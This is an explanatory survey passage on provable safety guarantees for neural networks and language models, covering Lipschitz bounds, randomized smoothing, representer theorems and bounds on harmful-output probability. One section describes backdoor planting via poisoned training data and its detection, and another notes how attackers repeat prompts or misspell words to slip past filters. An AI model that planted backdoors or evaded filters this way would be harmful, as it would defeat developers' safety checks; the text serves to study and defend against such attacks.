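The usual approach is to give every layer a constant of at most 1, so that the product stays at or below 1 at any depth. Orthogonal matrices are well suited to this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so they neither amplify a change nor shrink the differences needed for classification.

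The largest networks of this kind are image classifiers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters and improved little when made larger. Their networks have one to two billion parameters. They keep the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and move information around the image by shifting parts of it one position horizontally or vertically. They chose shifts because, as they prove, a standard filter that slides over a single image channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips the sign of its values.

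On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they raised the share of images that are both correctly labelled and certified at a radius of 1 by up to eight percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. That radius is small for a photograph. If an image has 150,528 input numbers between 0 and 1, changing each by about 0.0026 moves the image a distance of 1, and that change is less than one step on the usual brightness scale.

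Lower sensitivity doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two small image classifiers, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Both label about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is poor for this task. When the researchers altered the images to cause errors, the network with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger changes.

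### Why attention has no global constant

Hu and colleagues left attention out of their networks because its sensitivity is hard to control. Each attention score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, so the effect of a small change in one token depends on how large the other tokens are.

A head with three tokens, each a single number, shows the problem. Let the query, key and value of each token equal the token itself, and let the tokens be x, r and −r, with r positive. When x is 0, all scores are 0, the three weights are equal, and the head's output for the first token is 0. If x rises slightly, the score of r rises and the score of −r falls, so the weights shift towards r. Near x = 0, the output grows by (1 + 2r²)/3 per unit of x, which is 67 when r is 10 and 6,667 when r is 100. Since r can be arbitrarily large, no L works for every input.

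The constant is finite if the inputs stay within a fixed distance of zero. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that a real model has only finitely many possible inputs, so this condition always holds. But the constant can still be very large, and one bound that Luo and colleagues quote grows roughly with the square of the allowed distance and the square root of the number of tokens. Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, has a similar weakness because it divides the numbers by their spread, which greatly magnifies small changes when the numbers are almost equal.

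Researchers have proposed several replacements for standard attention:

- Distance-based attention scores a pair of tokens by how close the query is to the key. Its constant no longer depends on the size of the inputs but still grows with the length of the text.
- Cosine attention, used in a design called LipsFormer, first rescales queries and keys to length 1. The known bound on its constant grows with the square of the number of tokens.
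- Attention with stronger scaling divides the scores by the length d of the key vectors, where the standard version divides by √d. It has a constant of 1 if the inputs have a size of at most 1.

### Language models with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues used the stronger scaling to train transformers whose Lipschitz bound holds throughout training. They removed layer normalization and limited the spectral norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also changed the *residual connections*, which normally add a block's input to its output. Even when each block has a constant of 1, this addition can double the bound at every block, so 24 blocks could multiply it by 2²⁴, or about 17 million. They replaced the sum with a weighted average, which keeps the constant at 1 as long as the block's constant is 1.

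Their largest models have 145 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small, and predict the next token of text from the internet. The researchers varied the limit on the weight matrices, which they measured with a rescaled spectral norm:

| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
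| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (standard model) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The model with a bound of 10 is far weaker than the gap in accuracy suggests. Its average loss corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the standard model. A model that matched the standard one needed four times as much training text and had a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is useless as a certificate. Once the limit on the matrices exceeds 1, the numbers inside the network can grow, and the bound for attention grows with them. The weighted average then no longer prevents the constants from multiplying from block to block.

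These results don't show that an accurate language model must be this sensitive. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. That is plausible, but small internal values don't prove that its sensitivity is low. A smaller model trained on Shakespeare, with about 2 million parameters, did well with a bound below 2, so the conflict between accuracy and a low bound may depend on the size of the model and the difficulty of the text.

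LipNeXt has since shown that size alone is no obstacle, but only for image classifiers without attention. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, says that networks built from standard layers have a Lipschitz constant, but still makes an exception for attention.

### What BlockCert proves about TinyLlama

Lipschitz constants can also show how far apart two versions of a model can drift. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, compares a transformer with a copy whose blocks run in a simpler program that is easier to inspect. If the copy of block i is never off by more than εᵢ, and both versions of block i have a Lipschitz constant of at most Lᵢ, then the outputs of the two models differ by at most

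$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \varepsilon_i \, L_{i+1} L_{i+2} \cdots L_{K-1}$$

where K is the number of blocks. Each error passes through all the later blocks, and each of those can magnify it. Andric proved this theorem in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

The theorem holds for any model that meets its conditions, but Andric doesn't prove that TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, meets them. The theorem requires each εᵢ to hold for every possible input, whereas Andric measured the errors only on four short prompts and ten harder ones, which together contain 341 tokens. His "certificates" record these measurements and digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the calculation. As Andric says, they don't bound the error on any other prompt.

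The measurements are also an easier test than they sound, because the copied blocks have the same structure and weights as the originals. The errors come only from differences between the two programs. On the ten harder prompts, the two models predicted the text almost equally well. This confirms that the copying worked, but copying a model doesn't simplify or explain it.

Andric bounded the blocks' Lipschitz constants by combining bounds on attention with bounds on the feed-forward network, each block's other main part. The feed-forward bounds hold only within a limited region of inputs. The combined bounds for five blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all the blocks after the first had a constant of 160,000, the theorem would allow an error in the first block to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁹. The largest difference Andric observed anywhere in the model was 2.13.

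In one experiment, he measured this growth directly by reducing the output of the feed-forward network in block 15 to about a third of its size. This changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final internal state by up to 42.23, so the six later blocks magnified the change about tenfold on these prompts. With a constant of 160,000 for each block, the theorem would allow them to magnify it by a factor of about 10³¹.

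### Averaging over noise

*Randomized smoothing* avoids having to bound the network at all. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the label that wins the most votes. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved the radius that has become standard for this method:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the center of the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

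Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the example, 90% of the cloud lies in the region where the classifier gives the winning label. In the worst case, the region's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement. The boundary is then 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, a distance of 0.64 in this example. The cloud has to move that far before half of it crosses the boundary and the vote is tied. This argument doesn't depend on the network's structure, so it works as well for a large transformer as for a small one.

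Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies of the image. If all of 100 copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.933, so the largest radius we can certify is 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the number Cohen and colleagues used for each image, the lower bound on p_A rises to 0.99993 and the largest radius to 3.8σ. A thousand times as much computation therefore makes the largest radius only about two and a half times larger. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognize.

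The guarantee covers the vote, not the original classifier. Suppose a classifier labels a clean photograph "dog" but labels 90% of its noisy copies "cat". The smoothed classifier then labels the photograph "cat", and the certificate shows that small changes to the photograph won't alter this label. The certificate doesn't cover what the original classifier does with the photograph or any image near it. To get the guarantee, a company has to deploy the smoothed version, which runs the network many times for each answer.

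Brau and colleagues still treat randomized smoothing as one of the main certified methods, but they consider the computation it requires and its merely probabilistic guarantees serious obstacles to using it. Gaussian noise doesn't work on words, so some prompt filters use related methods that delete or alter parts of the text.

### Using spectral norms to predict test error

Spectral norms also appear in *generalization bounds*, which limit how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training data. Intuitively, a less sensitive network is less able to memorize individual examples. Luo and colleagues describe the standard argument, in which the bound on the gap between training and test performance grows in proportion to the Lipschitz constant.

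Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved a well-known bound of this kind in 2017. They start from the share of training examples on which the correct label wins by less than some gap γ. The error rate on new examples can exceed this share by an amount that grows roughly as

$$\frac{\lVert W_1 \rVert \times \cdots \times \lVert W_K \rVert}{\gamma \sqrt{n}}$$

for n training examples with inputs of length 1. The full bound has further factors, which usually make it larger. With a product of 3, a gap of 0.6 and 60,000 examples, this expression is about 0.02, so it would allow two extra errors per hundred examples. With the 24-layer product of 2.8 × 10¹¹, it would take about 2 × 10²³ examples just to bring it down to 1. An error rate can't be higher than 1 anyway, so a bound above 1 contains no information.

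Newer analyses of transformers still multiply the layers' constants. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) bounds the constant of a feed-forward network by (BN)^(h+1), where B is the largest weight, N is the width and h is the number of hidden layers. With weights of at most 1, a width of 1,000 and 11 hidden layers, the bound is 10³⁶.

A much simpler alternative is to test the classifier on 10,000 new examples. Developers can then be 95% confident that its true error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, whatever its spectral norms are. As with the self-driving car's test miles, neither result holds once an attacker chooses the inputs.

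### Finding poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to the training data may plant a *backdoor*, for instance by adding pictures of dogs with a small yellow square and the label "cat". The trained network then works normally except on pictures with the yellow square. In 2018, Brandon Tran and colleagues proposed finding such training examples by the traces they leave in the network, which they called *spectral signatures*.

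For each label, their method collects the lists of numbers that the network computes internally for the training examples and subtracts their average. It then finds the direction in which these lists vary the most, the direction of the largest singular value. If the poisoned examples form a separate cluster, this direction should point towards it. The method removes the examples that lie furthest along this direction, and the developers train the network again.

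This works only if the poisoned examples are far enough from the rest. Suppose they make up 5% of the examples with a given label, and the ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the centres of the poisoned and clean groups are a distance D apart, the separation adds 0.05 × 0.95 × D² to the variance along the line between them. This exceeds the ordinary variance only if D is more than about 4.6. At smaller distances, normal differences between pictures can hide the poisoned group. Tran and colleagues' proof assumes an even larger separation.

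Developers can't check this assumption directly, because they would need to know which examples are poisoned. An attacker who knows about the method can also try to design poisoned examples that the network represents much like normal ones. The proof applies only when the two are represented clearly differently, so finding no poisoned examples doesn't show that the data is safe.

### Stability is not the same as safety

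A model that answered every prompt with the same bomb-making instructions would have a Lipschitz constant of 0 and a perfect stability certificate, because changing the prompt would never change its answer.

The opposite problem is that safe behaviour sometimes requires high sensitivity. "Can I mix bleach with water?" and "Can I mix bleach with ammonia?" differ by one word, but the second mixture gives off toxic gas. A model that had to treat them alike would get at least one wrong.

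Researchers can measure the distance between two texts by the number of characters they need to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a method for training small text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 under this measure. If a prompt filter used such a classifier and blocked "How do I build a bomb?" with a large enough gap between its scores for blocking and allowing, it could guarantee that it would also block "How do I build a b0mb?" But "How do I build a tomb?" is also one character away from the original question, so the same guarantee would make the filter block it too.

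Sensitivity bounds are most useful when small input changes shouldn't matter, as with noise in a camera or an aircraft's sensors. With language, someone first has to decide which changes should alter the answer, and they can't determine that from character counts or distances between embeddings.

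## What would a representer theorem guarantee?

Sensitivity bounds limit how much a network's output can change, but they don't show which training examples an answer depends on. Some older learning methods have a *representer theorem*, which states that the trained predictor's output equals a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples, so each example's contribution can be calculated exactly. If language models had this form, developers could trace each output to particular documents and limit the effect of any one of them.

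### The classical theorem

The theorem applies to *kernel methods*, which were popular before large neural networks. A *kernel* k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. It turns each input into a possibly infinite list of features, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A predictor f combines an input's features with a list of weights w in the same way. Training looks for the w that minimizes the errors on the training examples plus a penalty that grows with the predictor's *norm*, which is the length of the vector w.

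George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved the first version of the theorem around 1970. It says that the best predictor always has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, k(x, x_i)$$

where x₁ to xₙ are the training examples and each αᵢ is a single number.

The proof starts by splitting w into u + v, where u is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature lists and v is perpendicular to all of them. Multiplying v by the features of any training example gives zero, so v has no effect on the training errors. But a nonzero v makes w longer, because ‖w‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², and this increases the penalty. The best w therefore has v = 0, so it is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature lists.

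*Kernel ridge regression*, which penalizes squared errors and the squared norm, gives a simple example. Suppose there are two training examples with labels 1 and −1. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. If K is the table of similarities and I is the identity matrix, the best weights solve (K + I)α = y, which here means

$$2\alpha_1 + 0.5\alpha_2 = 1, \qquad 0.5\alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2 = -1$$

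The solution is α₁ = 2/3 and α₂ = −2/3. The predictor outputs 1/3 for the first example and −1/3 for the second. The penalty makes these outputs closer to zero than the labels are. The predictor's squared norm is (2/3)² × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5) = 4/9, so its norm is 2/3.

The norm works like a Lipschitz constant, with the distance between two inputs measured by their features:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \lVert f \rVert \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}$$

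The two examples are 1 apart by this measure, so their outputs can differ by at most 2/3, which is exactly how much they differ.

### What developers could prove

The most obvious use of a representer theorem is tracing an output to its sources. If a new input has a similarity of 0.9 to the first example and 0.4 to the second, the first contributes 0.6 to the output and the second −0.27, for a total of 0.33.

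Developers could also bound the effect of adding or removing an example. If they delete the second example and retrain, the first example's weight falls to 1/2 and the output for the new input becomes 0.45. Dropping the second term without retraining would give 0.6, because the first example's weight would stay the same. In this setting, adding an example never moves any output by more than half the gap between the example's label and the predictor's previous output for it. A predictor trained on the first example alone outputs 0.25 for the second, whose label is −1. The gap is 1.25, so adding the second example can't move any output by more than 0.625.

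Finally, developers could bound outputs far from the training data. If an input's similarity to each of the two examples is at most 0.01, the output is at most 4/3 × 0.01, or about 0.013. A system that acts only on outputs above 0.1 would then provably do nothing in unfamiliar situations. This requires a kernel whose similarities shrink with distance, which not all kernels have.

### Infinitely wide networks

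A neural network learns its own features, so the classical theorem doesn't apply to it directly. However, a single small training step looks much like a kernel method. When training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on example xᵢ, the output for another input x changes in proportion to

$$\Theta(x, x_i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_j} \, \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

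This is the *neural tangent kernel*, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same weights affect both outputs in the same way.

The difficulty is that the kernel changes during training. For example, the tiny network f(x) = abx has two weights, a and b, and its kernel is (a² + b²)xx′. If both weights start at 1, an input of 1 has a similarity of 2 to itself. Training the network to output 4 for that input raises both weights to 2, and the similarity rises to 8.

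Jacot and colleagues proved that this change disappears when the layers become infinitely wide and the starting weights are random with a suitable scale. Each weight then barely moves, and the kernel stays fixed. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to several other kinds of training, including a standard one for classifiers.

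They also used it to certify predictions. They let every pixel of an image change slightly, calculated the resulting range for each similarity, and combined the worst ends of these ranges. For an infinitely wide two-layer network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, this certified predictions against changes of up to 0.008 per pixel on average. Ordinary interval bounds on finite networks gave 0.0073 at a width of 1,000 but only 0.0003 at a width of one million, so the kernel form helps for very wide networks, where interval bounds fail. But it doesn't limit outputs far from the data, because under this network's kernel, doubling an input doubles its similarity to every example and therefore the output.

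Real networks have finite width. Chen and colleagues bound the difference between a finite network and its kernel version by an expression that shrinks like ln m/√m as the width m grows. But the bound also contains the factor R^(3L+1), where L is the number of hidden layers and R limits how far the weights move. With R = 2 and 22 layers, this factor is about 1.5 × 10²⁰, so the width would have to exceed 10⁴⁰ to cancel it.

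The fixed kernel also leaves out much of what makes deep learning work. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that an infinitely wide network only combines random features, while finite networks can learn useful ones from data. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise concludes that a fixed kernel can't be the core of deep learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes part of this and defines features that evolve even in the infinite-width limit. Even if that is right, it doesn't make a finite language model a kernel method.

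### Certificates against false labels

Researchers have used the kernel form to prove guarantees against attackers who tamper with training data. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) certified predictions against an attacker who alters some of the training inputs. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) did the same for false labels, but its method was practical only for a few hundred training examples.

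In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) made the calculation much faster by limiting the weight of each example so strictly that all the weights end up equal, whatever the labels are. With two possible labels, 1 and −1, the prediction is then the sign of the sum of yᵢk(x, xᵢ). Suppose five examples contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, for a total of 0.9. Flipping the label of the largest contributor lowers the total to 0.1, and flipping the next one lowers it to −0.5. No other choice of labels lowers the total faster, so it is proven that one false label can't change the prediction but two can.

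On CIFAR-10, this method could certify some predictions even with 1,000 false labels, 2% of the training set. An earlier method certified none beyond 500. But the certified network is infinitely wide, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. Its inputs are features computed by another network, which was trained on the images without their labels, and the proof takes that network as given. The strict limit on the weights can also reduce accuracy.

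### Fine-tuned language models

A fixed kernel is more plausible when developers *fine-tune* a model, meaning they train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, because the weights then usually move less. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on 14 language tasks, in which training often followed a kernel method closely when the task was presented as predicting a missing word.

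In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) encourage this behaviour with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. They bound the difference between the fine-tuned model and its kernel approximation, to which the representer theorem applies. The bound assumes squared errors, which aren't the usual choice for language models. It grows with training time and depends on how sensitive the model and its gradients are to changes in the weights. A stronger penalty keeps the approximation closer but can stop the model from learning the task.

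Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* that pretrained language models don't meet the assumptions of the tangent kernel theory. They still found that the kernel changed little in direction while they fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters. Its cosine similarity to the starting kernel, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.99. But even at a cosine of 0.99, their theorem allows each training step to differ from the fixed-kernel prediction by about 14% of the largest step the fixed kernel permits.

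Even a perfect approximation would explain only what fine-tuning changed. The fine-tuned model has the form

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, k(x, x_i)$$

where f₀ is the original model and the examples all come from fine-tuning. If f₀ could already explain how to make a nerve agent, the sum contains no trace of where it learned this.

### Representer points

Another approach applies the theorem to the last layer alone. This layer multiplies a list of features h(x), which the earlier layers compute, by a matrix of weights W. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, add the penalty λ‖W‖² to the average training error. They assume that training has reached a *stationary point*, where small changes to the weights no longer affect the total to first order. The pull of the training examples on W then exactly balances the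 pull of the penalty, which gives

$$W h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, h(x_i) \cdot h(x), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}$$

where Lᵢ is the error on example i and sᵢ is its list of scores. An example contributes a lot if its features resemble those of the new input and its own error still pulls strongly on the weights.

The formula is exact only at a stationary point. Elsewhere, its error is the remaining gradient divided by 2λ and multiplied by the features. Yeh and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for an image classifier, so dividing by 2λ would multiply any remaining gradient by 500. Because that classifier was already trained, they fitted a new last layer to imitate its outputs. The fitting took less than a minute and the imitation was almost perfect, but the exact sum describes the imitation rather than the original classifier.

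The method is useful for finding mistakes in data. In one test, Yeh and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 40% of a set of car and horse pictures, then checked the examples with the largest weights first. They found about as many wrong labels as with influence functions, a rival method, and the corrected data produced a more accurate classifier. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes representer points as more numerically stable than influence functions but notes that they use only the features entering the final layer.

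This seriously limits what the theorem can guarantee, because the earlier layers learned from the same data. Removing an example changes the features as well as the weights, and the theorem doesn't limit how much the features change. The formula could in principle apply to a language model, whose last layer also multiplies features by a matrix. But developers don't normally train language models to a precise stationary point, and the sum would need a term for every training token, which can mean trillions of terms.

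### Exact theorems for finite networks

Some theorems cover finite networks by describing which functions in a very broad class fit the data best. In 2021, Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak proved that with a penalty for how sharply a function bends, one of the best solutions is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no more hidden nodes than training examples.

With a single input, such a function can join the points with straight lines. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), it is f(x) = x − 2ReLU(x − 1). This is a sum over nodes, not training examples, so it doesn't separate the contribution of each example. It also doesn't limit the output far from the data. At x = 10, the output is −8, although every label is 0 or 1.

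In 2019, Michael Unser proved a related theorem for deep networks in which training also chooses the nonlinear functions. *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains* (2025) shows that, on finitely many inputs, every function in the spaces it studies equals a finite deep network. These results describe what an ideal solution looks like, but nobody can show that a language model's training found an ideal solution to a problem of this kind.

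*Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks* (Shilton, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) instead describes exactly how one training step changes a finite network, but the formula is much more complicated. Take f(x) = abx again, with both weights at 1, and suppose one example pushes each weight up by 0.1 and another pushes each up by 0.2. For an input of 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.3² = 1.69. The first example alone would have added 0.21 and the second 0.44. The remaining 0.04 comes from the two together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

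Shilton and colleagues' formula includes such joint terms for any number of examples. Their kernel depends on the weight change, so calculating it requires knowing the step's result first. The theorem covers one step of plain gradient descent, without a penalty, in a fully connected network. Language models use attention and train for many thousands of steps, usually with more elaborate methods. Shilton and colleagues leave other network structures and penalties to future work.

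In 2020, Pedro Domingos proposed adding up the tangent kernel over a whole training run, and Chen and colleagues derived a version with simpler weights under further conditions. But computing the similarity between a prompt and a training example then requires the network's gradients for both at every moment of training. A guarantee for all prompts would need bounds on those gradients for all prompts, and finding those bounds is probably no easier than bounding the network itself.

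### Estimating the influence of training data

For large models, researchers therefore use *data attribution*, which estimates how training examples affect outputs but proves nothing about those outputs. The best-known tool, the *influence function*, calculates how an output would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training, then uses that rate of change to estimate the effect of removing the example completely.

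In the two-example predictor, for the input with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, the influence function predicts that removing the second example raises the output by 0.062. Retraining without that example raises it by 0.117, almost twice as much. The error is large partly because the second example is half the data. Each example matters less in a large dataset, but training a neural network can still produce quite different weights after a small change.

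In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using approximations to make the calculation feasible. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, instead searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's output word for word, though a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the output.

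Wang and colleagues used an approximate tangent kernel to choose training data. From 1.8 million general examples, they picked 9,000 that should push the model in the same direction as 1,000 examples from a field such as medicine or law. Adding them raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the specialist examples alone. This is good evidence that the method selects useful data, but it doesn't show that its estimate for any particular example is accurate.

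Researchers can check an estimate directly by removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the results. Doing this routinely for a large language model takes far too much computation, so they test on smaller models or on fine-tuning. They often report how well the predicted and actual changes correlate over many removals. Even when the correlation is high, the error for one example can be large. Since an attacker needs only one such example, a certificate would have to limit the worst error.

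### Why the sources of an output don't show that it is safe

No published safety guarantee for a large language model seems to rely on a representer theorem. The label-flipping certificates come closest, but they apply to small classifiers in the infinite-width limit.

Such a guarantee would also not establish whether the outputs are acceptable. Suppose the two-example predictor is a prompt filter. The first example is a harmless request labeled 1 for "allow", and the second is a dangerous one labeled −1 for "block". Swapping the labels changes the weights to −2/3 and 2/3. The norm is still 2/3, the bound far from the data is unchanged, and every output still traces exactly to the same two examples, but the filter now allows the dangerous request and blocks the harmless one.

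Correct training data doesn't solve the problem either. A model could combine a chemistry textbook with a list of household products, both harmless, to explain how to make a poison. Conversely, it could draw on reports of poisonings to warn against mixing bleach and ammonia. Tracing an answer to its sources can help developers understand why a model gave it, but they need some other way to tell whether the answer is harmful.

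## What can be proven about how often a language model produces harmful output?

Suppose developers have chosen an oracle to decide which outputs count as harmful. A language model that draws its tokens at random almost always has some chance of producing a harmful output, so researchers try to bound that probability rather than prove it is zero. So far, they can do this rigorously only for short responses to particular prompts.

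### Why "never" is usually false

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and softmax turns the score zᵢ of token i into the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model computes each token's probability using an exponential, which is always positive. Every token therefore has some chance of coming next, and every response within the length limit has some chance of being produced, unless the computer rounds a token's probability to zero. If a harmful response has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.001, the model produces it about once in 10³⁰ tries.

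Developers can make some responses impossible by excluding tokens. *Top-k* sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling draws from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Greedy decoding* always takes the single most likely token, so each prompt has only one possible response, and one run shows whether the oracle accepts it. But the most likely continuation can be harmful. When Wadhwa and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 prompts meant to elicit insecure code, greedy decoding produced insecure code for 85 of them.

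Safety training usually makes harmful responses rarer without making them impossible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call training *support-preserving* if every response that was possible before it remains possible afterwards. They prove that if a model could give a harmful response to some prompt before such training, it still can, because the training multiplies each response's probability by a positive factor, and a positive probability therefore stays positive. In a common mathematical model of safety training, the factor is proportional to e^(βr), where r is a score for how good the response is and β sets the strength of the training. If βr is −20, e^(βr) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is very small but still positive.

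The theorem doesn't apply when developers exclude tokens, and it doesn't give the size of the probability that remains. Dutt and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that any filter limited to a fixed number of queries to the model per prompt lets harmful outputs through at a rate above some positive constant. This is false as stated, because a filter that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" needs no queries and lets nothing harmful through. The claim would need a further assumption, such as that the filter must let useful answers pass. The theorems behind it also have only proof sketches.

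Dutt and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter either. Their filters drew up to 64 responses to each prompt and picked one that looked low in risk. For a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters, one of these filters cut the share of harmful outputs from 24% with one draw to 12% with 16 draws and 9% with 64. They interpret the slowing decline as a limit that more filtering can't get below. But the share was still falling at 64 draws, and they identified harm by keywords, which can flag harmless text. A filter that has to return one of its draws also can't help when all of them are harmful. Still, the probability of harmful output is usually above zero, so developers need to know how high it is.

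### What sampling can show

The simplest method is to draw n responses independently and count the harmful ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 harmless responses and no harmful ones, developers can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful output is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million harmless responses. If one response is harmful, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of responses, so they need about 4.7 million.

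One in a million is not a strict standard for a popular product. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At a billion requests a day, that rate would allow a thousand harmful outputs daily. To show that they should expect fewer than one a day, developers would need about three billion harmless responses, and the oracle would have to judge each one.

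The bound also holds only if users write prompts like those in the test. Suppose developers have shown that the rate is below one in a million for ordinary users, but one real user in a thousand is an attacker whose prompts succeed 1% of the time. The attackers alone bring the overall rate to one in 100,000, ten times the limit. An attacker can also resend the same prompt, and one that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

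Changing the model's settings can have a similar effect. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. A value of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens. In one example in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Mahdi Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 but four at a temperature of 1, with the same model and prompt.

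### How BEAVER bounds a probability

Anyone who can run the model's weights can calculate the exact probability of any response, so they can add up probabilities instead of estimating them by counting responses. Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, does this for one prompt at a time.

BEAVER arranges the possible responses in a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. One run of the model gives the probability of each new branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end. The ends of all the paths explored so far make up the *frontier*. Some are complete responses that the oracle has accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved.

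At each step, BEAVER picks the unresolved end with the highest probability. If that end is a complete response, the oracle judges it. If not, BEAVER runs the model on it and replaces it with the possible continuations.

Suppose a prompt asks for Ann's email address, and the oracle rejects any response that contains it. To keep the tree small, suppose the address is a single token. The last column of the table gives the bounds on the probability of an acceptable response:

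| Step | Result | Accepted | Rejected | Unresolved | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt | "No" 0.64, the address 0.32, other tokens 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Run it after "No" | End marker 0.60, other tokens 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Judge "No" | Acceptable | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 to 1 |
| Run the model after the address | End marker 0.30, other tokens 0.02 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 to 1 |
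| Judge the address | Violation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.70 |

After three runs of the model, responses with a total probability of 0.60 are proven acceptable, responses with a total probability of 0.30 are proven violations, and the remaining 0.10 is unresolved. The probability of an acceptable response must therefore lie between 0.60, if all the unresolved responses are violations, and 0.70, if all of them are acceptable.

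The bounds are valid after every step, so a user can stop at any time. Every possible response either already has a verdict or continues an unfinished response, whose probability equals the total probability of its continuations. Running the model therefore only divides the unresolved probability among the continuations. Each verdict moves some of that probability to the accepted or rejected total, which can only narrow the bounds.

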